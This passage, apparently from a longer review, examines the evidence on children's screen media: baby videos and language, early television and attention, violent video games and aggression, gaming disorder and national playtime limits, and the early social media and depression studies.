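By then two teams had used randomised trials to answer an easier question, whether babies learn words from videos. Robb and colleagues (2009) assigned children to watch a baby video or not over six weeks, and found no sign that watching taught them words. DeLoache and colleagues (2010), in *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?*, tested whether children aged 12 to 18 months learned the words that a popular DVD was meant to teach. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Do Babies Learn Vocabulary From Baby Media?*, the study divided 96 families into four groups. In the first, children watched the DVD alone several times a week for four weeks, and in the second, families watched it together. In the third, parents had no DVD but tried to teach the same words during everyday activities. The fourth, a control group, did neither.

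The children who watched learned no more of the words than the control group, even when a parent watched with them. Children whose parents taught them the words learned the most. Parents who liked the DVD tended to think their child had learned more from it, which helps explain why so many customers were satisfied.

The team that ran the 2009 trial also tested a Baby Einstein video. As NEJM Clinician reports, Richert and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 88 Californian children aged 12 to 25 months to watch it five times every two weeks for six weeks, or not at all. They tested the children on the video's 30 words and found no overall effect. Children who had first watched Baby Einstein at a younger age had lower language scores, which Zimmerman cites as a sign of possible harm. But families chose when each child started watching, so this comparison has the same confounding problem as the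 2007 survey.

These trials are good evidence that babies learn few if any words from such videos, but much weaker evidence that the videos are harmless. With about 24 children in each group, DeLoache's team could reliably detect only a difference of around 0.8 standard deviations. A DVD that taught well would probably have produced a difference that large, since the test covered exactly the words on the disc. Trials this small would have missed a small effect on general vocabulary, and they ended too soon to detect any effect that took longer than a few weeks to develop.

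Researchers can check whether a baby video teaches by testing children on a short list of words. A test of harm would need far more children and years of follow-up, and the harm might show up in speech, sleep, attention or play. Researchers also can't ethically assign babies to heavy viewing.

The first test of whether the videos taught babies anything came 12 years after the first video. Such a test needs only a few weeks and fewer than 100 families, so babies' development does not explain the delay. Companies could sell the videos as educational without running a trial first. In 2011 the Academy asked for independent research on such claims and better standards from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

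### Early television and attention problems

The argument about harm had begun with attention rather than language. Christakis and colleagues (2004), in *Early television exposure and subsequent attentional problems in children*, used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows a large sample of Americans and their children. They had viewing data for about 1,300 children at ages one and three, and counted 10% of the children as having attention problems at seven. Each additional hour of television a day, at either age, multiplied the odds of attention problems by 1.09. That would raise a 10% risk to about 10.8%.

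Experts told Education Week (2004) that the study supported the Academy's 1999 advice. The study followed the same children over time, so attention problems at age seven could not have caused the earlier viewing. But parents of a restless one-year-old may turn on the television to get some peace, and the same temperament could later lead to attention problems at school.

The result also depended on how the researchers analysed the data. In 2010, Michael Foster and Stephanie Watkins reanalysed the same survey without assuming that each hour of viewing adds the same amount of risk. They found an association, if any, only at very high levels of viewing, and it disappeared when they added two more control variables.

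One choice was where to draw the line between a normal score and a problem. Christakis and colleagues drew it at 120 on a scale where higher scores mean more trouble paying attention. In an early conference version of their work, Brand, Dixon and McBee (2019) tried every cut-off from 110 to 130 and found significant effects only at 123 and 124. If television did cause attention problems, it would be strange for the effect to vanish when the cut-off moved by two points. The researchers also found that children with a difficult temperament watched more television, as one would expect if parents use it to calm them.

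In *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems*, McBee, Brand and Dixon (2021) ran 848 analyses on data from 2,108 children. They varied the statistical method and other decisions that researchers could have made differently. Only 166 of the analyses (19.6%) found a statistically significant association between television and attention problems, and most of those relied on choices they considered questionable. Psychologists have used a similar method, specification curve analysis, in the dispute over social media.

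McBee and colleagues showed that the 2004 result is too fragile to support a warning to parents. An effect as small as the one first reported could still be real and miss significance in most analyses of a sample this size. The 19.6% figure can't be compared with the 5% of tests that come out significant by chance when there is no effect, because all 848 analyses used the same survey and many differed only slightly. It also isn't the probability that television harms attention. Foster and Watkins had already given good reason to doubt the 2004 result after six years. The more thorough check took another 11 years, although it used the same survey.

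### Recent cohort studies

Cohort studies in other countries have had mixed results. *Early Television Exposure and Children's Behavioral and Social Outcomes* found that television at 18 months predicted hyperactivity and inattention at 30 months in Japan. About a third of the children in that study watched four hours or more a day at 18 months. In Scotland, Kuehhirt and Klein (2018), in *The social stratification of early TV consumption*, found no association between early viewing and vocabulary or reasoning at age five, and only very small associations with conduct problems.

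*The effects of tv/video viewing hours on later ADHD symptoms* (Murray, Casey and colleagues, 2025) is a British analysis of nearly 14,000 children born around 2001. It compared viewing at age three with parents' reports of hyperactivity and inattention at five, on a scale from 0 to 10. To reduce confounding, the researchers gave more weight to children whose viewing was unusual for their background, which made the groups more alike in measured factors such as poverty, early temperament and parents' mental health.

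| Viewing at age three, compared with one to three hours a day | Difference in symptoms at five, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| More than three hours, before adjustment | 0.26 higher |
| More than three hours, after full adjustment | 0.15 higher |
| Up to one hour, after full adjustment | 0.01 lower, not significant |
| None, after full adjustment | 0.47 higher |

The largest difference was for children who watched no television, who did worse than those who watched some. There were only 147 of these children, and their families probably differed in ways the adjustment had missed. The team checked for this by running the same analysis on kindness and sharing, which viewing time should hardly affect, and the children who watched nothing stood out there as well.

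The result for more than three hours is more believable, but adjustment had already shrunk it by two-fifths, and the groups still differed in parents' education. The true effect may well be smaller than 0.15, or zero. Murray and colleagues want a trial that reduces heavy viewing among preschoolers. Such evidence also arrives slowly. Parents reported the viewing in these data in 2004, and it was mostly ordinary television and videos.

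Language researchers now study which words children learn. *Videos and Vocabulary* (2025) puts viewing among under-twos at about two hours a day. According to PsyPost's *High rates of screen time linked to specific differences in toddler vocabulary*, the study found that body-part words such as "nose" made up a smaller share of heavy viewers' vocabulary, and words for people a larger share. Parents often teach body parts by touching and naming them, so it is a reasonable guess that viewing displaces some of this teaching, but the association can't confirm it.

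### Official guidance from 2016 to 2026

The Academy softened its advice in 2016, before most of this work. *Pediatricians Shift Stance on Electronic Media Use for Young Children* (Samuels, 2016) reports that the Academy stopped discouraging all media before age two and accepted that good programmes could have some educational value from 18 months if parents watched too. It suggested a limit of one hour a day for children aged two to five. Its statement, *Media and Young Minds* (2016), described the research as still limited.

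In 2019 the World Health Organization recommended no screen time for one-year-olds and at most an hour a day for children aged two to four. It called these recommendations strong but rated the evidence as very low quality. The UK's Chief Medical Officers also published advice that year, but they set no time limit because they considered the research inconclusive.

The American and British positions on time limits have since reversed. In January 2026 the Academy replaced its 2016 advice with a policy that sets no time limit, as EdSurge's *New AAP 'Screen Time' Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* (2026) reports. The new policy puts more weight on how companies design their products and on what screens displace. Two months later the British government issued its first national guidance for under-fives, after a review by an expert panel it had set up in January. The guidance advises no screens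 before age two except for shared activities such as video calls, and no more than an hour a day after that, according to the Independent's *Government issues new screen time guidance for under-5s* (2026). It also warns against AI toys.

The British panel considered sleep and physical activity as well as language and attention, so no single study can settle whether its one-hour limit is right. But Murray and colleagues found practically no difference in attention between children who watched up to one hour and those who watched one to three. The evidence for watching together is also mixed. BBC News' *Screen time for under-fives should be limited to one hour a day* reports that watching with an engaged adult is associated with better cognitive development than watching alone, but parents who watch with their children may also talk to them more at other times. DeLoache's trial found that watching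 together had no benefit for learning words.

Parents seem to like having a set time limit. The UK government's *New guidance on screen use for children aged 5–16* reports polling in which 86% of parents supported the guidance for under-fives. But if the harm isn't there, a limit can also lead people to blame parents unfairly. Wallace Dixon, one of McBee's co-authors, told the Association for Psychological Science that people could "ease up on blaming parents" who let very young children watch television.

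| Date | Baby videos and early screen use |
|---|---|
| Wide adoption | 2006 at the latest, for watching any screen before age two |
| First public alarm | 1999 at the latest |
| First study | 1973 at the latest for television and language; 2007 for baby videos |
| First credible causal evidence | 2009–10 that baby videos teach few or no words; none yet on lasting harm |
| Acceptance | 1999 by the American Academy of Pediatrics, relaxed in 2016; 2019 by the World Health Organization; 2026 by the British government |

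## Video games: violence and compulsive play

Complaints about violent video games began while most children still had to go to an arcade to play them. In 1976 the American National Safety Council objected to Death Race, in which players scored points by driving over screaming stick figures. The fear that children can't stop playing is almost as old. In 1981 the British MP George Foulkes proposed a law to control Space Invaders and similar games, which he said were addicting young people. The House of Commons rejected it by only 20 votes. Home consoles spread more slowly than television sets had. By 1999, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation, 70% of Americans aged 2 to 18 had a console at home.

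### From Senate hearings to the Supreme Court

The American senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl took up video game violence after the release of Mortal Kombat, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out the loser's heart. At hearings on 9 December 1993 and 4 March 1994, senators questioned representatives of Nintendo, Sega and other companies. The industry avoided legislation by founding the Entertainment Software Rating Board in September 1994, which still gives games age ratings. The senators had little research to draw on. Psychologists had been studying games and aggression since the mid-1980s, but at the end of 2000 Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman found only 35 research reports on violent games.

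In April 1999, two students who liked to play the shooting game Doom murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado. The following March, Anderson told a Senate committee that violent games caused short-term aggression. In 2001, he and Bushman published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. Across 33 tests with 3,033 participants, the average correlation between violent games and aggressive behaviour was .19. The average was .18 in experiments and .19 in other studies. They concluded that the games made children and young adults more aggressive.

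One of their results fits that conclusion poorly. In the non-experimental studies, time spent on games of any kind correlated with aggression at .16, as strongly as a preference for violent games did. If violent content were the cause, a measure that ignored content should have had a weaker correlation. Boys play more and fight more than girls, which alone could make almost any measure of gaming correlate with aggression.

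The American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body of American psychologists, adopted Anderson and Bushman's view in August 2005. The APA's *Resolution on Violence in Video Games and Interactive Media* listed aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts and angry feelings among the effects of violent games and called for less violence in all games marketed to children. Anderson had written or co-written four of the five works it cited for these effects. The resolution also suggested that games might affect children more than television does, because players rehearse violent acts and win rewards for them. *Kids get aggressive after video games* (Wild, 2005) reported that the long-term effects were still unknown.

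California banned the sale and rental of violent games to under-18s in the same year. Game companies sued before the law took effect, and in June 2011 the US Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association. The majority treated games as protected speech, so California had to show that the ban was necessary to prevent actual harm. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the studies by Anderson and others "do not prove that violent video games cause minors to act aggressively". He noted that Anderson had estimated that the effects were about as large as those of television violence, which California had not restricted. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and attached a long list of studies. He thought legislators were entitled to rely on experts who believed the games did harm. The two judges disagreed mainly about who should bear the risk of a mistake,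 and less about the data. Under Scalia's standard, the ban would probably have failed even if violent games were somewhat more likely than not to do a little harm.

### How the estimate shrank

By then, Anderson and a larger team had published *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010). They described violent games as a causal risk factor for aggression and found little sign of publication bias, journals' preference for positive results. In the short-term experiments they rated best, the average effect on aggressive behaviour, expressed as a correlation, was .21.

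A correlation of that size depends on how researchers measure aggression. They can't let students hit each other, so they usually stage a fake contest. The player believes that he is racing another student to press a button and that the loser of each round will hear a blast of noise. He chooses how loud and how long the other student's blast will be, and the experimenter records his choices. There is no other student. But researchers never agreed on how to turn these choices into a score. They can use the volume, the length, the two multiplied together, the first round only or the average of all rounds. Malte Elson, a German psychologist, counted more than 150 scoring methods in 130 publications. In 2014 he and his colleagues applied several methods to the same data, and whether they found an effect depended on the method. It is also unclear how well a loud blast predicts violence outside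 the laboratory. A student who has just played an exciting game may only want to distract his opponent.

Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder checked the 2010 data for missing studies and published their reanalysis in 2017. In a conference abstract, *The Overestimation of Violent-Video-Game Effects in Experiments*, they objected that Anderson's team had used only one correction for publication bias, trim-and-fill, which often fails. If journals print mainly significant results, a small study gets published only when it happens to find a large effect, so published small studies show bigger effects than large studies do. Hilgard's team found this pattern in the experiments on aggressive behaviour. When Anderson's team kept only the experiments it rated as best, it excluded nearly all the non-significant results.

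Trim-and-fill lowers the estimate from .21 to .18. P-curve, which uses only the spread of the significant results, lowers it to .08. Hilgard's team concluded that the true figure was at most .15 and possibly as low as .02. An experiment needs about 140 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of .21, and about 960 to have the same chance of detecting an effect of .08. Four out of five of the best-rated experiments had fewer than 140.

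Sven Kepes, Bushman and Anderson replied that selective publication had distorted the research, but that the true effects were probably only modestly smaller than the published ones. Statistics alone can't settle this disagreement, because every correction relies on a guess about unpublished results. Tobias Greitemeyer, an Austrian psychologist, argues in *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* that some studies are bound to find no effect when the typical effect is not large. He is right, but his point also casts doubt on the older research. If the effect is small, most small experiments should have found nothing, yet most of those in the best-rated group reported an effect.

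New experiments can avoid the problem by being larger and fixing the measure in advance. They can also compare games that are more alike, since violent games tend to be faster and more competitive than the peaceful games used as controls. Hilgard, Engelhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Null effects of game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio*, point out that competition or frustration could explain some earlier results. They made four versions of one shooting game, varying its violence and difficulty, and randomly assigned 275 male students to play them. Afterwards they provoked each student and gave him a chance to behave aggressively. Neither the violence nor the difficulty of the game made a difference to how aggressively the students behaved. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Study Finds No Evidence That More Violent, Difficult Video Games Spur Aggression*,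 the team suggested that researchers may need to reconsider whether such experiments can reveal the causes of aggression. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected an effect of .21, but would probably have missed one of .08.

A few researchers have tested longer exposure. Dmitri Williams and Marko Skoric (2005) gave people a violent online game to play at home for a month and found little effect on aggression. Simone Kühn and colleagues (2018) had German adults play the violent game Grand Theft Auto V, a peaceful game or nothing for two months, and found no lasting difference between the groups. Both teams studied mostly adults, so they could not show how the games affect young children.

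Research on children has mainly followed players over time. Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull (2018) pooled 24 such studies with more than 17,000 participants, whose average ages ranged from 9 to 19. Among children who had been equally aggressive at the start, violent play predicted more physical aggression months or years later, with a standardised coefficient of .106, which is roughly comparable to a correlation. The coefficient fell to .078 when they also used every other control available in each study, such as family background. Scientific American covered the result under the headline *Yes, Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression, but Debate Lingers*, which treated an association as a cause. Confounding is still possible, for example if a new group of friends leads a child both to play violent games and to become more aggressive.

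Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, combined 28 samples covering about 21,000 young people and found an overall correlation of .059 between playing violent games and later aggression. They also gave each study a point for each of six good practices, including standard measures of aggression, independent ratings of how violent a game was, and preregistration, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the data. In the studies that followed more of these practices, the correlation was .012, not distinguishable from zero. Studies with longer follow-up found slightly smaller effects, although an effect that builds up over years should have been larger in those studies.

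The same team found that studies citing only research on their own side had an average correlation of .114, compared with .032 for the rest. Researchers' expectations may have influenced their results, though a researcher who keeps finding strong effects might also stop citing skeptics. The .012 figure needs some caution too, because Drummond and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance, and one of them, Christopher Ferguson, had been arguing against media-violence research for years. They also gave studies points for using clinical measures of aggression, which may miss ordinary shoving in the playground.

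Preregistration gives researchers less room to find what they expect. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) fixed their analysis in advance, then asked 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds which games they had recently played. They used official age ratings to measure the games' violence and had parents or carers report on the teenagers' behaviour. They found no association between violent games and aggression, and no threshold above which heavy play was associated with more aggression. Confounding is unlikely to explain this result, because most of the obvious confounders would create an association rather than hide one. By Drummond and colleagues' count, most of the 10 to 12 preregistered studies to that date had found no effect.

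| Source of the estimate | Evidence | Correlation or comparable figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bushman, 2001 | Studies of all designs | .19 |
| Anderson's larger team, 2010 | Best-rated short-term experiments | .21 |
| Hilgard's team, 2017 | Same experiments, corrected for publication bias | .02 to .15 |
| Prescott's team, 2018 | Follow-up studies, with all controls | .078 |
| Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019 | One preregistered survey | No association |
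| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | Follow-up studies, all | .059 |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | Follow-up studies with more good practices | .012 |

### Disagreement about what a small effect means

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele (2019) compared three of the rival meta-analyses: the 2010 one by Anderson's team, the one by Prescott's team, and Ferguson's from 2015, which found an average effect of about .06. They estimated how the true effects varied across studies, rather than looking only at the averages and whether they were significant. In all three, violent games were associated with more aggression in the great majority of settings, and the effect was almost always quite small. The opposing researchers had largely found the same numbers and disagreed about whether to call the effect a danger.

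Mathur and VanderWeele treated these effects as causal, which remains in doubt. Suppose the association of .078 reported by Prescott's team is entirely due to the games. Suppose also that half of all children play violent games heavily and 5% of the other half have a serious problem with aggression. If aggression follows a bell curve, about 6.8% of the heavy players would have such a problem. Among ten million heavy players, that would mean 180,000 more children with a serious problem, although no parent could detect the effect in one child. With a correlation of .012, the share would stay close to 5%. Drummond and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat anything below .10 as too small to matter. Two reviewers of their paper preferred different thresholds, one about .04 and the other about .20.

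The APA gradually narrowed its claim. In 2013 more than 200 scholars wrote an open letter asking it to reconsider its 2005 position. Ferguson explained in Stetson University's *No Link Between Video Games, Violence* that they wanted the APA to stop making declarative statements that could mislead the public. In August 2015 the APA replaced the resolution after a task force reviewed newer studies. It now held that violent games were consistently linked to aggression but that there was too little evidence on criminal violence or delinquency, as PsyPost's *Review confirms link between violent video games and aggression* (2015) reports. According to APA (2015), the task force found few studies of children under 10 and little research on how the games affect children as they develop, although people had justified thirty years of research mostly by concern for children.

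Ferguson objected that two members of the task force had earlier signed a brief supporting California's ban. In *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association’s 2015 Task Force*, he and two colleagues later reported difficulty reproducing the task force's meta-analysis. When they redid it, they found a negligible link with aggressive behaviour.

In March 2020 the APA revised its position again. It still reported what it called a small, reliable association between violent games and outcomes "such as yelling and pushing", but warned that blaming violence on games was "not scientifically sound". GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* summarised this as "no causal link" with violent behaviour, though the APA had said only that there was "insufficient scientific evidence" for such a link. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights'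 *Why We Need to Return to the Question of the Effects* (2024) says the APA's statement muddled public understanding. The APA's estimate of the effect on aggression had hardly changed since 2015. A passage of the 2020 technical report quoted by Gamepur still calls the effect "consistent and, on average, small".

The economists Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward (2016) compared weekly sales of violent games with violent crime in the United States and estimated that the games reduced crime overall. They think people playing at home have less opportunity to get into fights, which resembles the explanation for the fall in assaults on evenings when violent films were popular. Their design could detect only effects that appeared within weeks.

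### Whether compulsive play is a disorder

Early studies of compulsive play reported high rates. In 1998 Mark Griffiths and Nigel Hunt reported that about one in five of 387 British 12- to 16-year-olds were dependent on computer games, judged by questions adapted from the criteria for gambling and drug problems. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed Internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study in DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, which most American doctors use. A diagnosis requires five of nine signs within a year. Some of the signs are serious, such as putting a job or a close relationship at risk, but others apply to many keen players, such as thinking about a game between sessions or playing to escape a bad mood.

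The World Health Organization went further and made gaming disorder a full diagnosis in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases, which its member states adopted in 2019. A person with the disorder has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and carries on despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least 12 months. The definition does not include the number of hours played.

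Espen Aarseth and more than 20 other researchers had asked the organisation in 2017 to drop the proposal. They accepted that some people have serious problems with gaming, but argued that the research was poor and relied too heavily on the criteria for drug and gambling problems. Thinking about heroin all day probably indicates a problem, but a boy may think about football all day just because he likes it. They also feared that doctors would diagnose healthy children and that researchers would stop asking whether heavy gaming was a symptom of something else, such as depression.

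Hans-Jürgen Rumpf and colleagues replied in 2018, after some of the critics had repeated their case in a second paper. They argued that patients were already seeking treatment and that a recognised diagnosis would help them get it. They also warned that the games industry would benefit if experts played the problem down, and observed that many of the critics worked in media research rather than in clinics. The industry does have that interest, but this doesn't make the questionnaires any better. The clinical argument is more persuasive, because a teenager who has stopped going to school to play games needs help whether or not depression came first, and a diagnosis can be useful before anyone knows the cause. A diagnosis is less useful for judging how many children games harm, because it does not establish that games caused the disorder.

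Studies that follow players over time have produced conflicting results. Douglas Gentile and colleagues (2011) followed about 3,000 schoolchildren in Singapore for two years and classed roughly 9% as pathological gamers. Two years later, 84% of them still qualified, and children who became pathological gamers also became more depressed and anxious. Weinstein, Przybylski and Kou Murayama (2017) followed several thousand American adults for six months, and none of the few who met the criteria at the start still met them at the end. The two teams used different questions and studied different ages and countries, so it is hard to tell whether the condition lasts longer in children.

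Prevalence estimates vary for similar reasons. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) surveyed almost 19,000 people in four Western countries and estimated that 0.3–1.0% might qualify for the DSM-5 category. Matthew Stevens and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies from 17 countries and estimated 3.05%, or 1.96% when they used only studies with better sampling. Jia Yuin Fam (2018) found an average of 4.6% among adolescents.

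Questionnaires tend to overestimate how common a rare condition is. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 teenagers have the disorder, and that a questionnaire catches 90 of these 100 but also wrongly flags 3% of the healthy ones. That adds 297 false cases, so the estimated prevalence would be 3.9%, and more than three-quarters of the flagged teenagers would be healthy. Some teenagers also give joke answers. The higher estimates may therefore include many children whom a doctor would not diagnose with the disorder.

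The best evidence on whether ordinary gaming lowers wellbeing comes from Japan. During the pandemic, Nintendo Switch and PlayStation 5 consoles were so scarce there that shops held lotteries for the right to buy one. Hiroyuki Egami and colleagues (2024) surveyed people aged 10 to 69 and compared lottery winners with losers. Getting a console reduced psychological distress and raised life satisfaction, by 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations. Winners were chosen at random, so confounding is unlikely to explain the difference. But the result may not hold in normal times, when people have more other ways to enjoy themselves, and an average benefit does not rule out serious harm to a small minority.

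### Night bans and time limits

Some governments acted before the experts had agreed on a definition. From November 2011, South Korea barred online game companies from serving anyone under 16 between midnight and six in the morning, under what became known as the Cinderella law. Changyup Lee and colleagues (2017) estimated that the law added about a minute and a half to teenagers' sleep, and an analysis of self-reported play found no reduction in playing time. Children could get around the law by logging in with a parent's identity number or playing on their phones, where most games were exempt. The government announced in August 2021 that it would abolish the law.

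China has imposed much stricter limits. Its press regulator had been developing rules against game addiction since 2005, according to *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*. In November 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. From September 2021 minors could play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players must register with an official identity document, and the games log minors out when their time is up.

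Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested the 2019 limit with records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered about 7 billion hours of play in China by 2.4 billion player profiles, from 11 weeks before the limit to 11 weeks after it. The team defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. In an average week, the share of profiles playing heavily rose from 0.77% before the limit to 0.88% after it. The team had decided beforehand to count only a doubling or halving of the odds as meaningful, so it treated the rise as unimportant. Heavy play also increased over the same weeks in countries without such a law, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden, in some cases by more than in China. The 2021 limit had no visible effect either.

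Despite their size, these figures can't show whether the law worked, because Unity's records did not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in Unity's data and all of them had stopped, heavy play would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. A change in adults' habits could easily hide a drop that small. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge the problem but still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their data also came mainly from small developers, which were less able than Tencent to check ages and may have gained young players from the larger companies.

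Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time had fallen to 0.7% by September 2021, the first month of the stricter limit. Tencent was under political pressure and had good reason to publish such a figure, and it could count only minors who logged in as themselves. Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* cites survey evidence that about a third of Chinese minors got round the restrictions by using a parent's account.

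Surveys that recorded age suggest the 2021 limit did reduce play. Wang used a national survey to compare high-school students under 18 with those aged 18 and 19, before and after the change. Minors' daily internet use, which had averaged more than four hours, fell by about 56 minutes relative to the older students', and the share who played games at all fell by about 10 percentage points. In *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (2025), Zhou, Liao and colleagues surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of almost 11. They found that playing time had dropped from 60 to 44 minutes a day and put compliance at 93.6%. But 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week, and the law normally allowed only three. Offline games, which the law did not cover, may account for some of the difference. Children may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that they were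 breaking the rules.

The students didn't seem to benefit from the time they gained. Wang found no measurable improvement in study time, class rank or health, and a slight decline in reported wellbeing. A second test used mock university entrance exams taken by 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou in January 2022. Some had turned 18 during the autumn and were free to play again, while slightly younger classmates were still restricted. The two groups' results did not differ consistently, although in academic schools with good internet access, scores fell a little with extra weeks of freedom. Four months is a short time to improve an exam result, but if gaming had been seriously harming most of these students, removing much of it should have helped visibly.

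### What company logs added to self-reports

Game companies record when each player starts and stops, so researchers with access to these logs don't need to rely on players' memory. Dmitri Williams and colleagues (2009) compared the logs of about 7,000 players of the online game EverQuest II with the players' own estimates of their playing time. According to the logs, women played about four hours a week more than men. Women understated their playing time by about three hours a week, compared with one hour for men, so a survey alone would have shown only half of the difference.

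*Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect on Aggressive Affect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) used game logs to test whether playing violent games makes people angrier. Electronic Arts and Square Enix supplied six weeks of records for 2,580 players of two shooting games, Apex Legends and Outriders, and the players reported how often they had felt angry. The team compared each player's results across fortnights. People who had played more than usual were no angrier in the following two weeks. On the average estimate for Apex Legends, more play slightly lowered anger, but a drop of half a point on a seven-point scale would require 50 extra hours of play a day, which is impossible.

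The 50-hour figure makes the result look more certain than it is. At one end of the 95% confidence interval, 1.6 extra hours of play a day would be enough for a half-point change. Only 0.18% of the invited Apex Legends players and 2.78% of the invited Outriders players agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of the final sample answered the third survey. Participants were 33 on average, and the team measured angry feelings rather than aggressive acts.

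The records came from a larger project in which Matti Vuorre and colleagues (2022) linked the logs of 38,935 players of seven games to surveys of their wellbeing. They found that playing time had little or no effect in either direction, but players who felt they had to play reported lower wellbeing than those who wanted to. A newer study in the Oxford University Research Archive matched 703 American adults with their records from 150 Nintendo Switch games. Playing time did not predict wellbeing over any period from an hour to a year, but the sample was too small to rule out a meaningful effect.

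Logs have also changed researchers' understanding of heavy play. In the Chinese records used by Zendle and colleagues, most profiles showed less than one hour of play in total over 22 weeks, and fewer than one in a hundred counted as heavy in a given week. These figures can understate how much one person plays, because someone who plays several games may have several profiles. Heavy play also rose or fell in many countries without any new law, so simply comparing play before and after a law can be misleading.

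None of these log studies followed children. The researchers either studied adult volunteers or received data without ages. The companies hold years of records on young players, but nobody has yet linked a large set of children's logs to later measures of their behaviour or health.

| Date | Violent games and aggression | Compulsive play |
|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption | 1999 at the latest | 1999 at the latest |
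| First public alarm | 1976 | 1981 at the latest |
| First study | Mid-1980s | 1998 at the latest |
| First credible causal evidence | 2018–19 that short-term effects on adults are small or absent; none yet for lasting effects on children | None yet that games cause the disorder; one natural experiment in 2024 found that getting a console improved average wellbeing |
| Acceptance | 2005 by the American Psychological Association, narrowed in 2015 and 2020; rejected by the US Supreme Court in 2011 | 2013 as a research category in DSM-5; 2019 as a diagnosis by the World Health Organization |

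## Social media: the dispute over correlations

Teenagers first used social media on computers, and smartphones later gave them access to it all day. In late 2006, a Pew Research Center survey found that 55% of American 12- to 17-year-olds who went online used social networking sites. *Researching the Links Between Smartphone Behavior and Adolescent Well-being With the FUTURE-WP4* reports that 41% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had a smartphone in 2012 and 89% had one in 2018, so the share probably passed half in 2013 or 2014. Younger children took up social media later. *The representation of adolescent social media use* reports that the share of British 8- to 11-year-olds using it rose from 18% in 2018 to 63% in 2022, while the share of 12- to 15-year-olds rose from 69% to 93%.

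The American Academy of Pediatrics warned doctors about "Facebook depression" in 2011. Concern grew sharply in 2017, when Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, linked smartphones to a rise in teenage depression. Twenge and three colleagues had studied two large American surveys of school pupils and found that depressive symptoms had increased after 2010, especially among girls. Teenagers who spent more time on phones and other new media also reported more symptoms.

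### The argument from timing

Depression among American teenagers rose in the same years as smartphone ownership, but this is weak evidence that phones caused the rise. The yearly averages of any two things that increase steadily for ten years will have a correlation close to 1. Teenage depression would correlate about as well with the growth of vaping or video streaming. Yearly averages also can't show whether the teenagers who became depressed were the ones who used their phones most.

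Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and later the author of the bestseller *The Anxious Generation*, thinks the timing is stronger evidence than that. In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, he argues that American events such as the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting can't explain why girls in many other countries became depressed and anxious at the same time. This rules out purely American causes. But smartphones reached all these countries within a few years of each other, as did many other changes, so adding countries helps less than it seems to in identifying the cause.

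*World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) notes that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago. In the rest of the world, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is equally common there. Social media may do more harm in some cultures than in others, but timing alone can't show this. According to *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025), mental health difficulties among adolescents have been increasing for about three decades, so the increase began before smartphones.

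Twenge's team also tried to estimate how much of the increase digital media could explain, and thought it plausible that digital media accounted for "some notable proportion" of it among girls. In a letter published on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2018), a critic objected that the calculation treated girls who now used social media daily as if they had never used it in 2009. Many of them had probably used it at least occasionally. If so, their habits had changed less than the estimate assumed and could explain less of the increase.

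### How Orben and Przybylski arrived at 0.4%

Twenge's other evidence was a link between individual teenagers' screen use and their mood, which did not depend on timing. In January 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University published a large study testing that link. The University of Oxford's press release was titled *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019).

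Orben and Przybylski used the two American surveys from Twenge's paper, the Youth Risk Behavior Survey and Monitoring the Future, and added the British Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born around 2001. The three surveys covered 355,358 young people, most of them aged 12 to 18. Such surveys include many questions about mood and several about screens, and researchers had combined them in different ways. With so many respondents, even a correlation below .01 can be statistically significant, so a researcher who tries a few combinations is very likely to find a publishable result.

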